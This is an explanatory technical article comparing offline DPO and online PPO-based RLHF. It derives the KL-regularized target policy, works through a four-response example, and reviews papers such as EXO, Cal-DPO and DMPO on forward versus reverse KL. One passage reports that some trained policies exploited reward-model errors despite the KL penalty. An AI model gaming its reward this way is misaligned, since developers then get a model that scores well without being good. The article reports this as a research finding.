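# Offline DPO versus online RLHF: divergence direction or on-policy sampling

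## What DPO and online RLHF each optimize

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Much of that training uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use those judgements. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the judgements with a simple classification loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed has, in theory, the same solution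 as RLHF.

DPO and online RLHF often produce different models, and researchers disagree about why. Both are still in use. Nathan Lambert, who writes an online textbook on RLHF, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models with a DPO stage. His view, given in *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course, is that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. Most of the disagreement about why the methods differ is about details of a short piece of algebra.

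### Preference pairs and the reward model

Training starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, which developers have already trained on good example responses. This model is called the reference policy. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers typically sample two responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, and an annotator picks the better one. The prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser) form a preference pair.

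To get from choices to numbers, both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It posits a hidden score for each response, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of one response beating another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

$\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The DPO derivation relies on the fact that these probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same number to every response's reward for a given prompt leaves them unchanged.

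The reward model is often a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which maximizes the probability the model assigns to the annotators' choices. The scores are estimates, and there may not be a single true reward to estimate. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

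### The objective and its target policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious thing to do is to maximize its average. Korbak and colleagues explain why this goes wrong even when the reward is perfect: the best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, a failure they call distribution collapse. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

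$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and generally changes when the two are swapped. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a reward model fitted to human comparisons, the KL penalty and PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*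 (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the penalty token by token.

The objective has an exact solution. Both of its terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one average, of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. This is $-\beta$ times the log of a ratio, with $\pi$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ underneath. The lower half is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that and gives the target policy:

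$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Two lines then connect the objective to this target (they omit the arguments $x$ and $y$):

$$\begin{aligned} J(\pi) &= -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{Z\,\pi^*}\right] \\ &= \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \end{aligned}$$

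The first term of the last line does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The unique best policy is the target, $\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues made this identity central to how people think about language-model training, though the mathematics comes from older work on control as inference. They read it as Bayesian updating, where the reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the target policy is the posterior. RLHF is then one of several ways to approximate that posterior. Their appendix proves the identity for $\beta = 1$, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a shorter proof for any $\beta$.

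The identity holds only with the KL penalty, because without it there is no $\pi^*$ of this form for the policy to approach. Some developers have now removed the penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which train models to use tools over many steps, include no penalty toward a reference policy. The discussion below covers RLHF with the KL penalty, which is the form DPO was designed to match.

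### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and $\beta$ is 1. Later sections also use this example.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.251 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.309 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.155 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 2.388$, and dividing it by $Z$ gives the fifth. C and D have the same reward, but the target makes C twice as likely as D because the reference policy does. A has zero reward and still has a quarter of the probability. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would reduce A to about 0.056 and raise C to about 0.513.

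The reference policy has an average reward of 0.55 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.55. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, so its objective is about −0.30, well below where training began. The target policy reaches $\log Z$, which is 0.870. The reference policy falls short of this by 0.320 and the always-C policy by 1.173. These shortfalls equal the two policies' KL divergences to the target, which confirms the identity for this example.

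### From the target policy to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute the target policy for a real language model, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking the logarithm of the target policy's definition and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

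The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for every response to the prompt and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward. In the four-response example, the log-ratios of target to reference are −0.870, 0.130, 1.130 and 1.130, which are the original rewards minus $\log Z$.

What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices in terms of a policy alone. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood:

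$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the separate network's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, for every reward function some policy has an implicit reward that predicts the same preferences, so the substitution loses nothing. Lambert works through every intermediate step in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook.

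Differentiating the loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raises the preferred response}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lowers the rejected response}}\Big)\Big]$$

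Training moves against this gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred response and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. Researchers call the second effect a negative gradient. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5.

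The target policy is a stationary point of DPO, as the theory predicts, because opposing updates cancel there. Suppose the dataset compares A with C many times and the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing C in 88.1% of the comparisons and A in 11.9%. At the target policy, a pair that C won has weight 0.119, and a pair that A won has weight 0.881, so frequency times weight is the same in both directions. But the loss constrains only the gaps between log-ratios for pairs in the data, so comparisons of A with C determine the relative standing of A and C but not how much probability B and D should have.

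### PPO's loop, and where the responses come from

PPO works toward the same target by trial and error. At each step, the policy generates a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it (*RLCD*, 2023). The training code subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single response is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference, and compares the result with a typical score. An update then makes responses above the typical score more likely and those below it less likely, and the updated policy generates the next responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO, like DPO, has a negative gradient, because it lowers the probability of responses that score below the typical one.

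PPO learns from on-policy responses, which the current version of the policy generates. DPO in its original form is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of responses. Even when the reference policy generated the pairs, they are on-policy only for the first update, and each later update moves the policy further from the one that generated them. Some developers compromise with semi-online training, in which a copy of the policy periodically generates new responses.

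PPO generates new responses during training, but humans don't judge them. They are scored by a reward model trained on the same fixed preference pairs that DPO uses. For this reason, Tajwar and colleagues classify PPO-based RLHF as offline reinforcement learning, and they call it surprising that on-policy sampling helps at all. Any explanation of why the two methods differ has to show how PPO gets more out of the same labels, if it does.

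### Two directions of KL

The identity derived above has the trained policy first and the target second. That order is the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is an average over the trained policy's own responses. The forward KL swaps the two, and so averages over the target's responses:

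$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a forward-KL method in this sense, with the distribution of the training data as the target.

The forward and reverse KL penalize different mistakes. The forward KL heavily penalizes a policy that gives almost no probability to something the target often produces, because the ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large. Minimizing it tends to spread probability over all of the target's high-probability responses, even if some of it lands between or beyond them. This behaviour is called mode-covering, or sometimes mean-seeking. Under the reverse KL, a response that the policy never produces contributes nothing to the sum, so the policy can neglect part of the target with only a bounded penalty. The penalty is large when the policy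 produces responses that the target makes very unlikely. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate probability on some of the target's high-probability responses, which is called mode-seeking behaviour.

The direction of the divergence doesn't matter if the policy can represent the target exactly and training runs to convergence. Both divergences are zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so they have the same minimizer.

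Real policies may not be able to represent the target, because it weights whole responses by their reward, while a language model builds each response one token at a time. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that such models cannot match every distribution defined by this kind of weighting. When a model cannot match the target exactly, the best approximation depends on the direction of the KL. In the example with four responses, suppose the model can represent only the reference policy and a narrow policy with probabilities (0.002, 0.380, 0.412, 0.206), which almost never produces A. Reverse KL to the target favors the narrow policy, at 0.277 against 0.320 for the reference policy. Forward KL favors the reference policy, at 0.342 against 0.999, because A makes up a quarter of what the target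 produces.

Stopping early can also make the two directions produce different models, even when the policy can represent the target perfectly and both would eventually reach it. If each of the four responses has its own adjustable logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), one small step from the reference policy down the forward KL changes the logits of A, B, C and D in proportion to −0.349, 0.035, 0.209 and 0.105. A step down the reverse KL changes them in proportion to −0.330, 0.113, 0.145 and 0.073. The forward step raises C about six times as much as B, while the reverse step raises it only about 1.3 times as much. This is because the reverse step scales the change to each logit by how often the policy currently produces that response, and B is still more common than C. According to Tajwar and colleagues, preference-training methods share an optimum only with full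 coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation, and no real training run has either.

"Mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" describe tendencies and are easy to apply too broadly. The intuition behind them comes from the textbook example of fitting a single-peaked curve to a target with several peaks. Lambert warns that language models are not single-peaked, so this intuition may fail for them.

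### Fit direction and regularizer direction

The RLHF setup contains two KL divergences that the literature often conflates. The penalty in the objective, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, measures distance from the reference policy, where training began, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ measures distance from the target policy, where training should end up. Korbak and colleagues noted that these are different quantities. Each could in principle run in either direction, and the choices have different effects, so separate names are useful. The regularizer direction is the direction of the KL to the reference policy, and the fit direction is the direction of the KL to the target policy.

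Changing the regularizer direction changes the target policy. If the four-response example used the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the same rewards and $\beta$ still 1, the best policy would be roughly (0.263, 0.196, 0.361, 0.180) instead of (0.251, 0.285, 0.309, 0.155). B would be noticeably less likely and C more likely, and the best policy would no longer be the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Changing the fit direction keeps the original target and changes only which imperfect approximations count as close to it.

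*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common belief that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mode-covering does not reliably carry over to the regularizer, because the regularizer's direction determines the family of possible targets. A finding that a forward-KL penalty preserves or destroys variety is therefore not automatically evidence about DPO, whose derivation uses the same reverse-KL penalty as PPO. If the two methods differ in a KL direction, it must be the direction of the KL used to fit the policy to the target.

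### Three explanations

Ji and colleagues attribute the advantage of online RLHF over DPO to the direction of the KL divergence each method minimizes. They connect DPO to the forward KL in a theorem and conclude that DPO spreads probability across the target distribution, while PPO concentrates it on the peaks. A second explanation, which draws on experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, is that the advantage comes from training on responses the current policy has just written and lowering the probability of the bad ones. A third is that it comes from the separate reward model, which may learn more from the same preference pairs because it only has to judge responses, while a DPO policy has to both judge and write them.

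## The case that DPO fits a forward KL and PPO a reverse KL

PPO with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL between the policy and the target. Ji and colleagues argue that DPO minimizes the forward KL to the same target, and that this is why the two methods produce different models. Comparing DPO with PPO can't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the methods also differ in where their training responses come from and whether they use a reward model. Ji and colleagues therefore derived a loss, efficient exact optimization (EXO), that trains offline as DPO does but minimizes the reverse KL. They compared it with a generalized form of DPO.

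### One objective with two coefficients

PPO and DPO put $\beta$ in different places. In PPO's objective it sets the size of the penalty relative to the reward, and in DPO's loss it multiplies the policy's log-ratio. Ji and colleagues cover both cases by splitting $\beta$ into two positive factors, $\beta_r$ for the reward and $\beta_\pi$ for the policy, with $\beta_r\beta_\pi = \beta$. Their generalized objective is

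$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta_r\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \tilde\pi_\theta \propto \pi_\theta^{\beta_\pi}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta_\pi}$$

Here $\tilde\pi_\theta$ blends the trained policy and the reference policy. With $\beta_\pi = 1$, the blend is the trained policy, and the formula is PPO's objective. With $\beta_\pi = \beta$ and $\beta_r = 1$, the log-ratio of the blend to the reference policy is DPO's implicit reward plus a constant. Ji and colleagues prove that a policy with unlimited capacity reaches the same target, $\pi^*$, however $\beta$ is split.

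The same algebra that turned the RLHF objective into a reverse KL shows that maximizing $J(\theta)$ is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*_{\beta_r})$, where $\pi^*_{\beta_r}$ is the target policy with $\beta_r$ in place of $\beta$.

### Two distributions over K samples

That KL is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. Ji and colleagues approximate it by drawing $K$ responses from the reference policy and comparing two distributions over those $K$ responses alone:

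$$p_f(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_\pi \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\beta_\pi \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)}\big)}, \qquad p_r(i) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta_r\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(r(x,y_j)/\beta_r\big)}$$

The first gives each response a share based on how much training has raised its probability relative to the others, and the second bases the share on the response's reward. Neither needs an extra factor for the reference policy, because the responses are already sampled from that policy.

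The EXO loss is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_r)$ over prompts and samples, with the policy's distribution first. The generalized DPO loss is the average of $-\sum_i p_r(i)\log p_f(i)$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_f)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. It becomes the ordinary DPO loss when $K$ is 2 and a human choice, given probability 1, replaces the reward model's probabilities.

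The two losses can push the same response in opposite directions on the first training step. In the earlier example with four possible responses, let both coefficients be 1 and the four draws from the reference policy be A, A, B and C. At the start of training, $p_f$ gives each draw 0.25, while the rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 make $p_r$ equal to 0.083, 0.083, 0.225 and 0.610. A step down the generalized DPO loss changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to −0.335, −0.025 and 0.360, while a step down the EXO loss changes them in proportion to −0.375, 0.063 and 0.313. DPO lowers B because its share of $p_r$ is below 0.25, whereas EXO raises B because its reward is above the four draws' average of 0.75. On this first step, EXO weights each response by its reward minus the average reward, much as PPO compares each score with a typical one.

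### The two theorems

Ji and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that as $K$ grows without limit, the gradient of the EXO loss equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*_{\beta_r})$, which is $-1/\beta_r$ times the gradient of the generalized objective. EXO and reinforcement learning therefore update the policy in the same direction in that limit.

The proof uses two averages over many draws from the reference policy. The ratio $\tilde\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages to one, so $p_f(i)$ approaches that ratio divided by $K$. The term $\exp(r/\beta_r)$ averages to its normalizing sum, $Z$, so $p_r(i)$ approaches $\exp(r/\beta_r)$ divided by $KZ$. Substituting these into the loss gives a sum that weights each draw by $\tilde\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. These weights turn an average over the reference policy into an average over the current one, so the sum becomes the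 reverse KL.

Theorem 3.3 makes the same two substitutions in the generalized DPO loss. The weight on each draw from the reference policy is now $\exp(r/\beta_r)/Z$, which turns the average over those draws into an expectation under the target policy. The gradient is therefore that of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{\beta_r} \,\|\, \tilde\pi_\theta)$.

Both theorems hold for any setting of the model's parameters, so they apply throughout training, not just at the optimum, and to models that can't represent the target. This makes the argument stronger than the familiar point that the two methods share a solution. But the theorems require a large $K$ and a reward for every response, while DPO in practice uses two responses and a human choice between them.

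For ordinary preference pairs, Ji and colleagues give EXO a softened label. Instead of counting the preferred response as certain to win, they assign it probability $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, because a reverse KL to a label of exactly zero would be infinite. If $p$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the human choice, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXO}} = p\log\frac{p}{1-\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{\varepsilon}$$

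DPO's loss for the same pair is $-\log p$. The two losses have very different gradients on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. When the ranking is wrong by a gap of 4, DPO gives the pair about twice the weight it had at the start of training, and EXO gives it about a ninth of its starting weight. DPO puts the most weight on the pairs that are most wrong, while EXO puts little weight on them. This is the usual contrast between mode-covering and mode-seeking behavior, in a case with only two outcomes. EXO's gradient also falls to zero when $p$ reaches 0.999, whereas DPO's keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

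### Why the direction should matter

The argument only holds if the policy can't match the target exactly, which is why Ji and colleagues cite the proof by Lin and colleagues. Ji and colleagues also find this limitation intuitive, since a reward model only has to score finished responses. For example, it can give a mathematical proof a low score for an error in the last line. To match the resulting target, a policy would have to lower the probability of the proof's opening words to reflect exactly how likely they are to lead to such an error. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) starts from a similar premise and adds imperfect optimization as a second reason why DPO often misses its optimum.

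When a policy can't match the target exactly, Ji and colleagues prefer a reverse-KL fit. Users see only what a model generates, so generating responses that are poor under the target does more harm than leaving out good ones. A forward-KL fit keeps more variety, but they value that variety only if the extra responses are good. The reverse KL also includes the policy's entropy, which rewards some spread and keeps the policy from collapsing onto one response.

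Ji and colleagues see generalized DPO as the same kind of method as weighted regression in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions in proportion to how well they turned out. Earlier work had found weighted regression suboptimal when the policy was not expressive enough.

### Film reviews with a known reward

The cleanest experiment used a task where the true reward is known. Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier's log-odds as the reward. They trained some policies directly on preference pairs and others with a reward model fitted to the pairs. They then measured each checkpoint's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy on 512 review openings. A method is better if it achieves a higher reward at the same divergence.

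EXO did best both with preference pairs, where it beat DPO by a wide margin, and with a reward model, where it beat generalized DPO and PPO. It also reached a high reward in fewer training steps than DPO or PPO.

The strongest evidence came from changing $K$, the number of samples per prompt. Raising $K$ from four to eight brought EXO's results closer to convergence. Generalized DPO was better than ordinary DPO with four samples but got worse with eight. More samples should make each loss approximate its KL divergence more closely, so this decline would be expected if the forward KL is the wrong divergence to approximate. Bad data does not easily explain the decline, since EXO improved on the same kind of samples. Still, the trend covers only two values of $K$, on one task and with a small model.

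Ji and colleagues also drew 256 continuations of one review opening from the reference policy and estimated how strongly the target, the EXO policy and the DPO policy each reweighted them. Both trained policies had learned from preference pairs. The EXO policy closely followed the target on continuations that the reference policy often produces, while the DPO policy gave too much probability to those it rarely produces. Results were similar for other review openings. This is more direct evidence than a win rate because it compares the policies with the target. But it covers only responses that turn up in a few hundred draws from the reference policy, so it would miss any probability that DPO moved to rarer ones.

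### Summaries, dialogue and instructions

The next experiments used real human preferences. Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, learned to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to give helpful replies in dialogue (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset). The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method's responses beat the supervised fine-tuned model's, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4.

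| Method | Trained with | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, GPT-4 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference pairs | 68.3 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| EXO | preference pairs | 92.5 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| Generalized DPO | reward model | 82.7 | 70.0 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
| EXO | reward model | 97.3 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| PPO | reward model | 93.2 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 66.5 |
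| Best of 128 samples | reward model | 99.3 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 |

EXO beat its forward-KL counterpart in every column. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per comparison, so each of its win rates has a standard error of about four or five points. The gaps on TL;DR are far larger. The eight-point gap between generalized DPO and EXO in dialogue could be chance, though the reward model, which scored many more responses, ranked the two in the same order.

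The table gives weaker support to the claim that direction explains the gap between DPO and PPO. On TL;DR, moving from ordinary DPO to generalized DPO raised the reward-model win rate from 68.3% to 82.7% with no change of direction, which closed more than half of the gap to PPO. In dialogue, generalized DPO beat PPO according to both judges, even though it uses the supposedly inferior direction and never trains on its own responses. (Against the dataset's preferred responses, GPT-4 gave PPO a slightly higher win rate, 52% to 49%.) PPO is sensitive to its settings, and Ji and colleagues tried only ten configurations on these datasets, so a better-tuned PPO might have won. Still, the results support the claim that reverse KL beats forward KL, other things being equal, much better than the claim that this is why PPO beats DPO.

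How $\beta$ is split between $\beta_\pi$ and $\beta_r$ seems to matter less. Ji and colleagues held $\beta$ at 0.05 and trained EXO on dialogue with different splits. With GPT-4 as the judge, their preferred split, $\beta_\pi = 0.5$ and $\beta_r = 0.1$, won 83.5% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, while DPO's split won 81.0% and PPO's won 76.5%.

The largest experiment trained ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese-English chat model, to follow instructions, using 83,000 human preference pairs and 49,000 further prompts. EXO beat every baseline, leading the closest by 10% in GPT-4's evaluation and by 5% in the human evaluation. The human annotators made 900 judgements on 100 test instructions.

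Ji and colleagues acknowledge that mode-seeking also has a drawback. If the reward model is wrong about which responses are best, a mode-seeking method will concentrate on the wrong ones. They saw some policies exploit the reward model's errors despite the KL penalty, and they think the reward model's accuracy matters more for PPO and EXO than for a method that spreads its probability more widely.

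### What the comparison holds fixed

EXO and generalized DPO both train on several responses per prompt, sampled from the reference policy rather than the current policy and scored with the same reward model. They also use the same coefficients, learning rate and batch size. Both have a negative gradient, since each lowers the probability of sampled responses whose share of $p_f$ is too high. So an advantage for EXO can't come from on-policy sampling, a negative gradient or a separate reward model. The remaining difference is the order of the two distributions inside the KL, although Ji and colleagues published their tuning of the coefficients only for EXO and may have left DPO with less suitable settings.

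No direct comparison of PPO with DPO isolates the direction this well. EXO and PPO share a direction but differ in their sampling, so comparing them helps show the effect of sampling instead. EXO did better than PPO in every experiment without training on its own responses, so on-policy sampling was not necessary for a good result, at least on these tasks.

### Who has taken up the view

The idea has spread faster than it has been tested. The book *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as settled and calls the forward KL "the wrong direction". Independent tests of EXO seem rare. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) includes EXO as a baseline, with $\beta$ set to 0.01, but its formula for EXO omits the softened label, so it is unclear whether the comparison uses the original loss.

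Other researchers have built on the argument. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, start from a different complaint about DPO, that it can lower the probability of preferred responses as long as it lowers that of rejected ones more. Writing $s$ for a response's log-ratio of trained to reference policy, their loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) + \Big(s_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(s_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

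The first term is DPO's loss without the $\beta$. The two squared terms pull the preferred response's log-ratio up to a fixed positive value and the rejected response's log-ratio down to a fixed negative value.

Their first theorem concerns an idealized version of this loss that averages over all responses and uses their true rewards. Minimizing its DPO-like term is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL to the target, with a negative gradient on responses the policy gives too much probability to. This agrees with Theorem 3.3. They also cite Tajwar and colleagues for the contrary claim that DPO is mode-seeking. Their second theorem shows that the whole idealized loss is an upper bound on the reverse KL, so minimizing it encourages mode-seeking.

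As printed, that bound can't hold for every reward. In the four-response example, subtracting 0.870 from every reward leaves the target policy unchanged and makes $Z$ equal to 1. At the target, the reverse KL is then zero, but the idealized loss is −0.342, which is below the quantity it is meant to bound. The inequality needs at least an extra constant.

The experimental results don't depend on the bound. With Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, Xiao and colleagues raised accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 21.8% with DPO to 34.9% with Cal-DPO. The squared terms also stop preferred responses from losing probability, as they were originally meant to, so the gain may have nothing to do with the direction of the KL divergence.

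In their experiments on TL;DR, with the same Pythia-2.8B model that Ji and colleagues used, DPO's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries 57.6% of the time according to GPT-4. In the EXO paper, the figure was 30.5% for DPO and 55.0% for EXO trained on pairs. The two groups' training settings and GPT-4 prompts may not match, but a gap this large suggests that DPO could have done better than it did in the EXO comparison.

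### Diffusion models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, extend the argument to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. They generalize Diffusion-DPO, an existing method that trains these models on pairs of images, to many samples and show that its gradient then equals that of a forward KL over the whole sequence of denoising steps. Their own method, DMPO, reverses the direction of the KL as EXO does, using EXO's loss for pairs. They prove that DMPO's gradient matches that of RLHF when $\beta$ is 1, again with many samples.

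The results of a toy experiment with points on a plane matched the theory. The preferred points came from two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. The model trained with Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while the one trained with DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster.

The results for real images are harder to interpret. ImageReward scores images by predicted human preference. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.148 before preference training, 0.075 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.542 after DMPO. But supervised fine-tuning, itself a forward-KL method, scored 0.495, so something other than divergence direction must have limited Diffusion-DPO's score. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DPO scored almost as high as DMPO (1.224 versus 1.246).

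### Learning the target as a distribution

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) also concludes that a reverse-KL method should beat a DPO-like one, but gives a different reason. It drops the idea of maximizing a reward and assumes that there is an ideal language model, $\pi^*$, which people's choices reveal. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model but puts $\gamma\log\pi^*$ in place of the reward, so the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

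$$\sigma\big(\gamma\log\pi^*(a \mid x) - \gamma\log\pi^*(b \mid x)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply differences in probability show up as preferences. Three training methods follow from this assumption. One maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices and resembles DPO. Another, preference distillation, first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to reproduce the preference probabilities that the reward model predicts. The last fits a reward model and then minimizes the reverse KL, which gives the RLHF objective plus a bonus for entropy.

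All three come with a guarantee that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the bounds for the DPO-like method and the reverse-KL method are

$$\frac{C_\Pi \ln|\Pi|}{\gamma^2 n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n} + \frac{C_R \ln|R|}{\gamma^2 n}$$

$|\Pi|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of policies and reward models under consideration. The coefficients $C_\Pi$ and $C_R$ are large when the dataset poorly covers the responses that the ideal model would write. Poor coverage multiplies the difficulty of choosing among all the policies in the first bound, but only the difficulty of choosing a reward model in the second, which is an easier problem under the assumptions of the analysis.

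So the advantage comes from coverage and a simpler reward model to learn. The proof doesn't rely on mode-seeking. It assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the ideal model exactly, in which case the argument of Ji and colleagues would give no reason to prefer either KL direction.

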